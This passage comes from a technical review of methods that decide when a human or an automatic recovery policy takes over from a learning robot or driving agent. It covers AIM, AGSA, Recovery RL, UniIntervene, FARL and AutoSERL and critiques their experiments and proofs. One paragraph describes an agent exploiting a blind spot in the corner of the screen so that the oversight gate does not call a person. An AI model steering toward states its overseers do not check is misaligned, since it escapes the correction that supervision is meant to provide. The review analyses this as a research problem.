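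Cai and colleagues argue that calls become rarer because the values fall as the agent improves, but a relative threshold doesn't guarantee this. If all values fall by the same amount, the threshold β falls with them, and 5% of the stored states still lie above it. Calls become rarer only if the agent's current states rank lower than its earlier ones, for example because it no longer drives into trouble.

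In a simple test on a road with traffic cones and one roadblock, AIM's gate called the expert less often as training continued. After 2,000 steps, it called only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000, it no longer called at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it made no calls. ThriftyDAgger, which also uses percentile thresholds, still called at both obstacles after 4,000 steps.

The limit ε also determines when a takeover ends. The agent regains control once the squared distance between its proposed action and the expert's is within ε. At step 3 of the cone example this distance is 0.52, so with ε = 0.3 the expert would keep control. AIM computes ε after the warm-up as the average squared distance between the agent's and the expert's actions in the states where the expert acted.

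### AIM's results with neural experts

Cai and colleagues tested AIM in MetaDrive. The expert was a neural network that had trained for 20 million steps and completed 84% of its test drives. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps on which the expert had to watch or act. The researchers trained each method five times and tested every agent without the expert on 50 drives over unfamiliar maps.

| Method | Expert actions | All training steps | Success alone |
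|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

(EnsembleDAgger's agents reportedly completed 54% of the route on average, which is hard to reconcile with 60% of drives reaching the destination.)

AIM's lead over PVP depends on how the budget counts effort. PVP's expert watches every step, so PVP used up its budget after 2,000 steps, during which the expert acted only 400 times. On the same budget, AIM's agent practised for 7,700 steps and received nearly five times as many expert actions. The result shows that AIM makes better use of the expert's attention when watching counts as much as acting, but not that its gate picks better moments than an expert who watches.

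Other measurements suggest that AIM and PVP pick about equally useful moments for the expert to act. Over the same number of training steps, they needed similar numbers of expert actions. Cai and colleagues also trained new agents on only the expert actions each method had collected, leaving out AIM's warm-up. With equal amounts of data, the new agents had nearly the same success rates.

Comparing AIM with ThriftyDAgger is a fairer test of the gate, because both agents learned by the same imitation rule. ThriftyDAgger received slightly more expert actions and had more practice, but it succeeded on only 58% of test drives. Cai and colleagues report that AIM improved on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In MetaDrive, the two methods used almost the same number of expert actions, so AIM's gain there was in the success rate.

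AIM used fewer expert actions than ThriftyDAgger in MiniGrid, a grid world in which the agent must find its way through a series of doors. It reached 63% success with 400 expert actions, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000. The neural expert succeeded 78% of the time.

Unlike the success rates, two further comparisons are set up in a way that favours AIM. One counts how often the agent's action differs from the expert's by more than ε when the expert brakes or turns sharply, which is the same difference that AIM's gate learns to detect. The other scores each agent's agreement with the expert using the same kind of value function that AIM uses.

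### What AIM imitates

During the warm-up, the neural expert took over whenever its action differed from the agent's by more than a set limit. AIM's labels are based on the same rule. The experiment therefore shows that the gate can learn a rule its designers already knew, but not that it can learn when people step in.

AIM labels its data by comparing the agent's actions with the expert's. The expert's decision to intervene determines only which states enter the data and isn't used as a label. AIM therefore closely resembles SafeDAgger, whose gate also predicts disagreement with the expert. Unlike SafeDAgger, AIM evaluates the proposed action together with the state, updates its labels as the agent changes, and accounts for future steps.

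A gate trained to copy takeover records can learn that a danger was harmless because the expert looked away and didn't take over. AIM avoids this by leaving uninterrupted steps unlabelled, so if the expert misses a danger during the warm-up, the gate only loses an example.

AIM's disadvantage is that it assumes the expert's action is right. People's corrections in the *Q-OIL* recordings were often no better than the robot's own action, and AIM would still label the robot's action +1 if it differed enough from the person's. The gate would then trigger help that the agent didn't need, and the agent would learn to copy the worse action.

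This problem is hard to see when the expert is a strong neural one. When *Q-OIL* varied the skill of its simulated supervisors, most learning methods quickly reached a high success rate with a supervisor that always succeeded. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the expert is correct.

People also step in late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a person who assigns a cost to each of the agent's actions and takes over once the total exceeds a threshold α. If each slightly bad action has a cost of 0.1 and α is 0.5, the person takes over after five or six of them. Such a person would provide AIM's warm-up with states from the middle of the trouble but none from its beginning. Values spreading backward could make up for some of the delay, since with γ = 0.99 a warning loses only about 5% of its strength over five steps.

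*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), from the same laboratory as AIM, tested gates with a real human expert in MetaDrive, but did not test AIM. After 10,000 steps, ThriftyDAgger's agent succeeded on 45% of test drives and PVP's on 46%. The expert acted on 3,200 steps with ThriftyDAgger and on 4,900 with PVP, and also had to watch the other 5,100 steps with PVP. ThriftyDAgger's gate therefore removed the need to watch and reduced the expert's actions by about a third, with almost no loss in success.

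The paper's own method, PPL, did better than both, with 76% success from 2,900 human actions, but a person has to watch the agent throughout. PPL predicts where the agent's rejected action would have led and teaches the agent to prefer the person's action in those predicted states too. In this experiment, learning more from each takeover improved the agent far more than replacing the person watching with a gate.

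### How AGSA learns from verdicts and comparisons

Xue and colleagues object to training a gate to imitate human takeovers because people decide when to take over in real time, when they may be tired or careless, see the scene with a delay, or be too cautious near danger. In one of their driving examples, a gate trained on takeovers still tended to call the human when the car was safe, probably because danger was nearby. Someone who judges a request afterwards has time to think. Xue and colleagues also argue that people find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to perform the task perfectly.

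At each request, the person does three things:

1. They give a verdict, I(s), which is 1 if the state deserved a takeover and 0 if it didn't. Xue and colleagues also ask them to consider whether the request came in time.
2. They control the agent for a fixed number of steps, T, which is 4 in the main experiments.
3. They compare this takeover with their previous one and rate it as better (1), equal (0.5) or worse (0).

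The comparisons train a preference model, r(s, a), which gives each step a score. If R is the sum of the scores over a takeover, the model's prediction is

probability that the new takeover is better = exp(R_new) / [exp(R_new) + exp(R_old)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If R is 1.2 for the new takeover and 0.2 for the old one, the predicted probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's answers. The model can then score any step, including steps where the agent was in control.

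The gate itself is a gating value function, Q_g, which estimates the long-term value of calling the person, Q_g(s, 1), and of leaving the agent in control, Q_g(s, 0). The gate calls if Q_g(s, 1) is higher, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains Q_g with the following rewards:

reward for calling = I(s) + λ · (sum of r over the takeover)  
reward for not calling = λ · r(s, agent's action)

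The weight λ is 0.03. Q_g also estimates future rewards, so a call can be worthwhile because of the position it leaves the car in.

The agent gets −1 for its last action before a takeover and 0 for all its other actions. RLIF uses the same reward, except that a person decides when to take over instead of the gate. Luo and colleagues list as a limitation of RLIF that its algorithm has to learn from a mixture of the agent's data and the expert's. AGSA leaves the human steps out of the agent's training, so in the agent's data an attempt breaks off when the person takes over and continues T steps later. The agent can't pick up bad habits from the person, but it has to discover the right action by itself.

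The complete algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute Q_g(s, 1) and Q_g(s, 0) for the current state.
2. If calling has the higher value and the person has not just finished a takeover, store the agent's last action with a reward of −1. Let the person act for T steps, then store the verdict and the comparison.
3. Otherwise, store the agent's last action with a reward of 0 and let the agent act for one step.
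4. Train the agent, the preference model and the gating value function on the stored data.

In the cone example, the gate calls the person at step 2, so the gentle acceleration at step 1 gets the −1. The person then drives from step 2 to step 5, although two steps would have been enough. At step 6 the agent has to act even if a new danger has appeared, because one takeover can't directly follow another.

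The gate receives a verdict of 0 for a needless request, with no penalty, so only the small preference term can discourage such requests. It receives 1 for a justified request, but nothing from the verdict for keeping the agent out of trouble in the first place. The comparisons are also hard to interpret because successive takeovers start in different places. A takeover on an empty road may look better than one that narrowly avoided a cone, so a low rating can reflect poor driving, a late request or a harder situation.

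### AGSA's performance bounds

Xue and colleagues prove two guarantees. Let η be the expected return under the true reward, which neither the gate nor the agent sees, and let ε_r be the preference model's largest error for any state and action:

ε_r = max |true reward(s, a) − r(s, a)|

The bound for the behaviour policy, agent and person together, is

η(behaviour policy) ≥ max{ η(person), η(agent) } − 2ε_r / (1 − γ)²

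and the bound for an agent that has fully optimised its −1 and 0 rewards is

η(trained agent) ≥ η(person) − 4ε_r / (1 − γ)²

The proof for the behaviour policy starts from the preference model's errors. If each score is off by at most ε_r, the discounted errors in any value add up to at most ε_r / (1 − γ). Choosing between two such values loses at most twice that amount, and summing the losses over all later steps adds another factor of 1 / (1 − γ). For the trained agent, the proof assumes that the agent learns to avoid every state in which the gate would choose the person. Its actions are then nearly as good as those of the behaviour policy, and the two losses together give the factor of 4.

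(The published proofs contain slips. The appendix restates the first bound without its factor of 2. Missing minus signs in the second proof would make the trained agent beat the person by a margin that grows with the preference model's error. Restoring the signs leads to the stated bound.)

The guarantees are very weak unless ε_r is tiny. Xue and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so 1 / (1 − γ)² is 10,000. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100. The first bound permits a loss of 100, and so guarantees nothing, once the error per step reaches 0.005. The second bound does so at an error of 0.0025.

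Comparisons can't ensure such a small error. Every takeover has the same length, so adding a constant to all the scores changes both sums equally and leaves every prediction the same. The preference model could therefore fit the person's answers perfectly and still be wrong by that constant everywhere. If attempts could never end early, the constant would do little harm, because it would change the value of the gate's two options equally. But when a crash ends the attempt, a negative constant makes crashing early look better, and a positive one makes it look worse.

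The first proof also covers a gate trained on the preference scores alone. The actual gate is trained on the verdict too, which has full weight, while the preference scores have a weight of only 3%.

### Tests on simulated robots

Xue and colleagues tested AGSA on three simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Neural networks of low, medium and high skill took the person's place. The simulated comparisons used the true reward, so they were always correct. The simulated verdict was 1 if the expert's action had a higher estimated value than the agent's.

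The table gives averages over the three skill levels, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a reference expert. Each variant of AGSA changes one component.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| RLIF | 92 | 83 | 16 |
| AGSA with a gate that imitates takeover decisions | 90 | 6 | 77 |
| AGSA with a gate based on ensemble variance | 81 | 18 | 22 |
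| AGSA without comparisons | 72 | 36 | 83 |
| AGSA without verdicts | 82 | 100 | 85 |
| AGSA with preference scores as the agent's reward | −3 | 96 | 83 |

The researchers write that AGSA performed best on every task and at every skill level, but with the low-skilled expert on Walker2d, RLIF scored 115.2 and AGSA 114.2. RLIF's results varied by about 12 points between runs, so this is effectively a tie. On HalfCheetah, where AGSA's advantage is largest, RLIF was hurt by an inaccurate value function, which determined when its simulated supervisor stepped in. AGSA's verdicts also came from a value function, but the comparisons gave AGSA correct information about the true reward.

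The variant that uses preference scores as the agent's reward tests the bounds' assumption that the error is small everywhere. On Hopper, its agent did worse than a random policy. Xue and colleagues explain that the preference model learns from human steps and doesn't generalise well to an agent's steps, which contradicts the assumption. The full method still scored 94 on Hopper with the same kind of preference model, so the bounds can't explain its success there. The researchers explain it by arguing that a gate with only two options can tolerate noisy scores better than an agent with a more complicated choice of actions.

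The version without verdicts is the closest to the one the bounds apply to, and it performed fairly well on all three robots. Removing the comparisons reduced performance more, mostly on Walker2d.

The agent learns by the same rule in each of these variants, so they also allow a direct comparison between a gate trained to imitate human decisions and one trained on human judgements of requests. The two gates were nearly equal on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, the imitating gate learned faster at first but finished 10 points behind. On Walker2d, the imitating gate failed almost completely.

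AGSA's advantage over the imitating gate came mainly from the comparisons. With verdicts alone, AGSA scored lower than the imitating gate on Hopper and slightly higher on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, AGSA scored 36 and the imitating gate scored 6, but both results varied widely between runs. The strongest evidence for judged requests therefore depends on comparisons that a computer made without error, and it is unknown how accurately people make them.

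A bad gate does more harm when the agent learns only from the gate's decisions. Xue and colleagues also tested an earlier method in which the gate imitates takeovers and the agent imitates the expert's actions. It scored 35 on Walker2d, while the AGSA variant with an imitating gate scored 6. On the other two robots, where the imitating gate worked, AGSA's −1 reward produced much better agents than imitating the expert did.

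Longer takeovers also lowered AGSA's average, which fell to 31 on Hopper and 64 on Walker2d when the expert kept control for ten steps instead of four. The researchers suggest that long takeovers by an imperfect expert can end the attempt early, and that they shift the training data away from what the agent would encounter alone.

### The trial with real participants

For the driving trial in MetaDrive, Xue and colleagues recruited students who were used to keyboard controls but had little or no experience with the simulator. They added random delays and speed changes to imitate remote operation. They ran each interactive method three times, for 20,000 training steps per run, and tested the agents on new maps. A violation was a collision or a departure from the road.

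| Method | Steps involving a person | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Test return | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 5.78 | 264 | 40% |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 3.90 | 170 | 19% |
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 6.05 | 175 | 17% |
| Gate based on the estimated chance of success | 12,900 | 74 | 5.04 | 143 | 6% |
| Gate that imitates takeover decisions | 9,400 | 66 | 1.92 | 71 | 0% |
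| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 8.38 | 38 | 0% |

(The table leaves out two baselines without a gate, because their figures match those that Peng and colleagues had already published and so probably don't come from these students.)

AGSA involved people in 60% fewer steps than PVP and RLIF, and its agents succeeded about twice as often. All the methods in the table had the same amount of practice, so this comparison is fairer than the one between AIM and PVP. The students also rated AGSA as less demanding.

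AGSA's agents caused more violations per test drive than RLIF's, 5.78 compared with 3.90. But an agent that gets further has more chances to collide. Relative to the return, which comes mostly from progress along the road, the two were almost equal, with 2.2 violations per 100 points for AGSA and 2.3 for RLIF. With three runs per method, the difference per drive may also be partly due to chance. Still, nearly six violations per drive is a lot. PVP's agents caused fewer than one in Peng and colleagues' experiment, though that experiment had twice as much training and no added delays.

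The 0% for the imitating gate is limited evidence against imitated decisions, because its agent also imitated the students' delayed steering, while AGSA's agent ignored it. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the learning rule.

The step count probably also understates the time people spent. If every takeover lasted four steps, 7,900 steps would make about 2,000 takeovers, each with a verdict and a comparison. At ten steps per second, the rate that *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* gives for MetaDrive, a takeover would last 0.4 seconds, and a new one would come about once per second of driving. Nobody could drive and answer two questions at that pace, so the simulator presumably paused or slowed down for requests, which would add time that the step count doesn't include.

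### Why the two success rates cannot be compared

AIM's agents succeeded on 82% of test drives in MetaDrive and AGSA's on 40%, but the experiments were run under different conditions, so these figures don't establish that AIM is the better method. Both experiments also tested PVP, and the difference between its two success rates shows how much the conditions differed.

| Experiment | Supervisor | PVP's training steps | PVP's success alone |
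|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | People with a keyboard | 40,000 | 86% |
| Cai and colleagues | Neural network | 2,000 | 62% |
| *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* | Human expert | 10,000 | 46% |
| Xue and colleagues | Students new to the simulator, with delays | 20,000 | 17% |

PVP did far better after 2,000 steps with a neural expert than after 20,000 with the students, so the difference in conditions mattered more than the tenfold difference in steps.

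Comparing AIM and AGSA by their gains over PVP is also unreliable. AIM's success rate was 1.3 times PVP's and AGSA's was 2.4 times, but PVP had only about a quarter of AIM's training steps and exactly as many as AGSA. The two agents also depend on the supervisor in different ways. AIM's agent copies the expert's actions, so beginners who steer late would probably harm its performance badly. AGSA's agent ignores those actions, but this advantage wouldn't show with a near-perfect expert. A fair comparison would need the same people to supervise both.

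### Imitated decisions and judged requests

The two gates learn different things from the same event.

| Event | AIM | AGSA |
|---|---|---|
| The gate calls and the agent needs help | +1 for the agent's action, if it differs enough from the expert's | A verdict of 1 |
| The gate calls needlessly | No +1 label, if the two actions are close | A verdict of 0 |
| The person acts badly during a takeover | Possibly +1 for a good action by the agent | Possibly a low rating in the comparison |
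| The gate stays silent and the agent makes a mistake | No label | No verdict |

AGSA works better with a person who drives badly but judges well. Xue and colleagues assume that the person's judgements are accurate but don't measure this. They simulate these judgements by comparing single actions, and this kind of rule predicted real takeovers poorly in *Q-OIL*. Real judgements might still be better than takeover decisions because the person has time to think, but a person who hasn't been watching may not know what led up to the request.

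The gates in AIM and AGSA learn little from dangers they miss. AIM's expert watches for such dangers only during the warm-up, and AGSA asks for verdicts only when its gate calls for help. Warnings can spread to nearby states as values propagate backward, and in AGSA a crash can lower the estimated value of leaving the agent in control, but neither effect gives the gate a direct signal that it should have called for help. HIRL's overseer, by contrast, labelled every step of the human phase.

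This blind spot is more serious in AGSA than in AIM, whose agent imitates the expert and gains nothing by avoiding calls. AGSA's agent loses a point with every call, so its reward favours situations in which the gate does not call, whether or not they are safe. HIRL's Road Runner agent found such a situation in the corner of the screen. AGSA's gate keeps learning, but a person who answers only when called would not see the agent exploiting the blind spot.

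The person could also give verdicts on a random sample of steps at which the gate made no request. In the driving trial, a 1% sample would have meant about 120 extra verdicts, few compared with the 2,000 requests. But if one in 200 of the steps without a request were dangerous, the person would find, on average, less than one missed danger in that sample.

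## Overrides trained offline that recover without a person

AIM and AGSA need a person to act when the gate fires. HIRL's Blocker works without one, but it only replaces a single action with another. A robot arm that has jammed a part against the edge of a slot needs a sequence of movements to get free. Several research groups have built overrides that supply such a sequence, mostly by training a recovery policy on recorded data.

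### Learning danger from recorded accidents

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave the agent two policies. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over near danger. The gate between them uses a value function for risk:

risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · (average risk at the next step)

Here c is 1 if state s already breaks a safety rule, such as when the arm is touching an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The gate fires when the risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold. For a surgical robot, the researchers set γ_risk to 0.55 and the threshold to 0.05, so the gate should fire up to five steps before a certain collision.

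In Recovery RL, the gate and the recovery policy first learn from recorded accidents. For the surgical robot, the researchers repeatedly guided the arm towards the nearest obstacle and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which violated a constraint. Both parts keep learning while the agent trains, so the method isn't purely offline. But in a simulated task where an arm pulls one block from among others, leaving out the offline stage hurt performance far more than leaving out the later updates.

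When the recovery policy acts, the task policy's training data pairs the rejected action with the state that the recovery action led to. The agent can then learn that proposing a dangerous action leads to a detour. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed the block task.

Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and 3 times as many on the surgical robot. In most simulated tasks where violations occurred, the recovery policy was usually already in control at the time, so the gate had fired but the override had failed or started too late. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the gate had missed the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the gate could call a person in tasks where a recovery policy is hard to learn.

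### How UniIntervene estimates progress

UniIntervene (Deng et al., June 2026) responds mainly to stalled progress, as the supervisors in *Q-OIL* do. It builds on HIL-SERL, taking over most of the operator's corrections and leaving the learning algorithm unchanged.

Its basis is a value function that estimates from a camera image and a written instruction how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. The training data consists of recorded successes and failures. In a success with T steps, numbered from 0, step t gets the label

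t / (T − 1)

so the image halfway through is labelled 0.5. Every step of a failed attempt gets 0. Training moves the estimates towards the labels on successes and penalises any drop in value between consecutive steps of a success. It also ties each estimate to the next one, as in ordinary value learning, and lowers the estimates for states the data doesn't support.

On held-out recordings of insertion tasks, the average value was 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures. For picking up an eggplant, the averages were 0.53 and 0.24. A value that rises steadily from 0 to 1 averages 0.5, so the successes scored about as they should. However, the labels measure elapsed time, so they keep rising even if the arm hesitates for ten steps in a recorded success.

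A single image shows little about where the current action will lead. UniIntervene therefore gives the image, the instruction and the proposed action to a vision-language model, a network that processes pictures and text together. The model predicts the next image in compressed form, as a list of 1,024 numbers. One output head estimates the value of this predicted state and is trained to match the frozen value function's estimate for the real next image. Another head uses the prediction and recent values to estimate the risk that the attempt has stalled.

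### The risk score

The risk score adds up missing progress over the last K steps:

risk = (1 − V_t) · Σ γ_r^i · (ε − ΔV_{t−i}), for i = 0 to K − 1

V_t is the current value, ΔV is the gain in value at one step, and ε is the gain expected of a healthy attempt. Each bracket is therefore a shortfall in gain, and the discount γ_r gives older shortfalls less weight.

Suppose that ε is 0.02, the window is five steps long and γ_r is 0.9. If the value has been stuck at 0.4 throughout the window, every shortfall is 0.02:

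0.6 × 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≈ 0.05

If the value has instead risen to 0.4 by 0.03 per step, every shortfall is −0.01:

0.6 × (−0.01) × 4.095 ≈ −0.025

The formula doesn't set negative shortfalls to zero, so good steps can cancel bad ones. For example, four steps without gain followed by one gain of 0.1 give a risk of about −0.01, and the gate doesn't trigger.

The trigger converts the predicted risk into a score between 0 and 1 and fires when the score reaches 0.5:

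score = 1 / (1 + exp(−risk))

The score is 0.5 when the risk is 0, so the gate fires whenever the predicted risk is zero or more. If the true risk were cut off at zero, it would never be negative, so a gate that predicted it correctly would fire at every step.

Deng and colleagues included the factor (1 − V_t) to reduce the risk near the end of a task, but this threshold also defeats that purpose, because multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign of the sum. Apart from prediction errors, the gate fires when the weighted average gain over the window is no higher than ε.

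In the experiments, the window was eight steps long, γ_r was 0.9 and ε was 0.005. At that rate, a task would take about 200 steps. The two attempts shown in detail took 42 and 95 steps, so the gate allows progress well below the usual pace. But the margin for error is small. A complete stall at a value of 0.4 gives a risk of 0.017 and a score of 0.504, so an error of 0.02 in the predicted risk could keep the gate from triggering.

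(The appendix also describes a classifier for the trigger. It learns from intervention points that a program marks in recorded attempts where the value declines, flattens out or drops without recovering. The listing of the full algorithm uses only the risk score, so the classifier's role is unclear.)

### The memory and the recovery policy

When the robot stalls, UniIntervene uses a memory of earlier attempts to choose which state the robot should return to. To build this memory, a program searches recordings of the attempts for 8-step stretches in which the value rises by at least 0.4. For towel folding, it searches for 16-step stretches with a rise of at least 0.5. It found between about 3,600 and 41,000 candidates per task and kept 120, or 240 for towel folding, spread evenly over the stages of the task. Each entry pairs the state at the start of a stretch with the better state at its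 end.

When the gate fires, the system finds the entry whose starting image and instruction most resemble the current situation and uses that entry's end state as the goal. The recovery policy, trained to imitate the recorded movements between such start and end states, then produces eight actions towards the goal. The resulting steps enter the replay buffer, so the agent can learn from them.

When Deng and colleagues checked the lookup on their training recordings, the retrieved goals were on average 0.34 to 0.56 higher in value than the robot's current state. This is weak evidence about unfamiliar failures, and the researchers acknowledge that recovery may be less reliable when the memory holds nothing similar. The selection rule also favours stretches of fast progress, which need not begin with a failure. The memory can't contain a way out of a situation where every recorded robot stayed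 stuck.

### Results on five robot tasks

The researchers tested four methods on a real robot arm: an imitation policy fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations per task, HIL-SERL alone, HIL-SERL with a failure predictor, and HIL-SERL with UniIntervene. In the last three columns, the first figure is the trained agent's success rate and the second is the human intervention rate during training.

| Task | Imitation | HIL-SERL | With failure predictor | With UniIntervene |
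|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an eggplant | 95% | 90% / 28.7% | 85% / 20.4% | 95% / 10.0% |
| Insert a flexible tube | 30% | 60% / 30.2% | 60% / 22.1% | 70% / 15.8% |
| Insert a memory module | 10% | 85% / 32.3% | 75% / 27.9% | 95% / 12.1% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 65% | 85% / 30.5% | 80% / 21.9% | 90% / 10.9% |
| Fold a towel | 70% | 85% / 49.8% | 85% / 30.9% | 90% / 24.1% |
| Average | 54% | 81% / 34.3% | 77% / 24.6% | 88% / 14.6% |

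Deng and colleagues report a success rate 8.6% higher than HIL-SERL's in relative terms. Over all five tasks, UniIntervene's agents succeeded in 88 of 100 test episodes and HIL-SERL's in 81, a difference of seven percentage points that chance could produce. Each task had 20 episodes, so one episode changes a task's success rate by five points. HIL-SERL's 85% on the memory module is also below the 100% that Luo and colleagues reported for inserting a memory card, so the baseline may not have performed as well as it can.

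The reduction in human control is better supported, because it appeared in every task and the rates cover three training runs. The average fell by 57%, again in relative terms.

Deng and colleagues then removed one component at a time and repeated the eggplant and memory module tasks. The F1 score combines missed and false triggers into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Version | F1 score of the trigger | Success | Human intervention rate |
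|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.882 | 95% | 11.1% |
| Without predicting the next state | 0.878 | 90% | 15.8% |
| Without estimating its value | 0.845 | 85% | 18.7% |
| Without the risk score over time | 0.832 | 85% | 16.9% |
| Without a goal from memory | 0.882 | 85% | 16.1% |

(The paper's text gives the lowest F1 score to the version without value estimates, but its table gives it to the version without the risk score.)

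Every reduced version still needed far less human control than HIL-SERL, which averaged 30.5% on these two tasks. But three of the four lost the advantage in success rate, reaching 85% against HIL-SERL's 87.5%. Removing the goal from memory raised human control by five points even though the trigger stayed exactly as accurate, so an accurate trigger isn't enough if the override has no goal to move toward.

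### Predicting failures instead of stalls

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) present FARL in *Failure-Aware RL*. The method tries to prevent failures that a person would have to fix, such as a broken vase or a ball that has rolled out of reach. The agent has already learned the task from demonstrations and improves through practice.

Before this practice, a world model learns from recorded attempts, including failures, and a recovery policy learns from demonstrations of escapes from near-failures. Both then stay frozen. At each step, the world model predicts what will happen if the current policy carries on for a few more steps:

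risk = Σ γ_risk^i · (predicted failure at step i), for i = 0 to H

If the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts. As with MBHI, the prediction follows the agent's current policy.

FARL reduced failed episodes by an average of 43.6% across four simulated tasks, compared with the same learning algorithm without protection. In separate tests, the researchers replaced the world model with Recovery RL's risk function and the recovery policy with a planner. The table gives the number of failed episodes in a million training steps.

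| Simulated task | FARL | With Recovery RL's risk function | With a planner as override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck without leaving the area | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball into a goal without losing it | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Looking ahead helped most with the rolling ball, which keeps moving after the robot has touched it. FARL's results for the vase varied widely between runs, so the differences there may be due to chance. Even the best version failed hundreds or thousands of times, which would be unacceptable with real vases.

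On a real robot arm, FARL reduced failures by 73.1% across three tasks, with only 50 training episodes per task. The paper also reports that performance rose by 11.3% on average, which matches the agents' improvement over their own starting level. By the same calculation, the unprotected agents improved by about 15%, from a lower start. After training, FARL's agents had higher returns than the unprotected agents on two tasks and a slightly lower return on the third. Protection therefore didn't prevent the agents from learning, but these results don't show that it made them learn faster.

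Li, Lei and colleagues also prove that replacing risky actions improves learning, assuming that safe actions bring higher returns than risky ones and that the recovery policy nearly always supplies a safe action. The conclusion follows quite directly from these assumptions, and the difficult part in practice is training a recovery policy that meets them.

The failure predictor in Deng and colleagues' comparison classified pairs of camera frames, with recent values as an additional input, and had no world model to look ahead. Its F1 score was 0.33 on the memory module and 0.25 on the towel. The comparison shows that failures are hard to recognise in images when a badly seated module looks almost like a well-seated one. The original FARL was a different system that worked from tracked object positions, so the comparison doesn't test it.

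### Recovering along a single demonstration

AutoSERL, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, compares the arm's position with one recorded demonstration and has no trained gate or recovery policy. The researchers mark one point on the demonstration where the robot can safely retreat and another where it is in stable contact with the object.

One rule keeps the robot arm moving along the demonstrated path. At each step, a window moves one point along the path, and the system finds the point in the window closest to the arm. If this point is more than 2 cm away and lies ahead, a motion planner moves the arm to it. If the arm lingers, the window moves past it, and the planner soon moves the arm forward.

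Another rule detects stalls near the object. The system finds the closest point on the whole path and compares it with the one it found 20 steps earlier. If the two are less than 5 mm apart and the current one lies between the marked points, the arm retreats to the safe point and replays the demonstration up to the contact point.

The system also stops intervening permanently once the agent completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions. Without this rule, an agent learning to open a drawer improved for about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the agent's reliance on corrections and to false alarms, since the system can mistake small, careful movements for a stall.

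With all interventions switched off, the trained agents succeeded in all 50 test episodes on each of six tasks. The table gives the training time AutoSERL and HIL-SERL needed to reach this success rate. It also lists SERL, the forerunner of HIL-SERL, which receives no corrections and was trained for the same time as AutoSERL.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL | SERL's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min | 40% |
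| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 8 min | 0% |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0% |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 12% |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0% |
| Open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0% |

HIL-SERL and SERL each started with 20 demonstrations, while AutoSERL started with one. In the power plug task, AutoSERL's trained agent finished in 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

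The objects and the robot started in the same positions every time, which suited a method that follows a fixed path. In an additional test, the researchers varied the power plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, and AutoSERL still learned faster and more steadily than SERL. They acknowledge that one demonstration can't provide recoveries for many different kinds of failure. The rules also depend on each other. When the researchers removed the retreat but kept the sliding window, the agent did worse than SERL, because the window could guide it into a jam and leave it there.

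AutoSERL's results raise the question of how much of a recovery has to be learned. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested this on a robot policy that had finished training. On the same 324 test pairs, a learned correction system raised the success rate by 12.7 percentage points and a scripted retreat raised it by 17.9. The two results came from separate rounds of testing, so they don't establish that the retreat is better. Pausing the arm changed the success rate by less than two points. UniIntervene's ablations include no scripted retreat, so it is unknown whether UniIntervene outperforms a simple override.

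### Danger and stalled progress

A gate for danger estimates whether something unacceptable will happen soon, and a gate for stalled progress measures whether the attempt has been making progress, so each can miss problems that the other detects.

| Situation | Gate for danger | Gate for stalled progress |
|---|---|---|
| A car accelerates towards a traffic cone | Should fire before the collision | Silent, because the car is still getting closer to its destination |
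| A peg hovers beside a hole | Silent, because nothing can break | Fires after a number of steps without progress |
| A robot pushes a cup towards the edge of a table | Should fire if the recordings include similar falls | Fires only if the value stops rising or falls |

A stall gate can also fire later than a danger gate, which has to fire before the event and may not be allowed even one miss. A few wasted steps do little harm, and waiting helps the stall gate avoid false alarms. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) notes that progress may pause briefly because the estimate is noisy or because the robot is handling contact with an object. Its trigger fires when the lack of progress persists, or when the robot has gone a long time without exceeding its best progress so far. The second condition detects a robot that keeps moving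 back and forth. UniIntervene uses a window of eight steps, so it could misread the forward half of a slow back-and-forth movement as progress.

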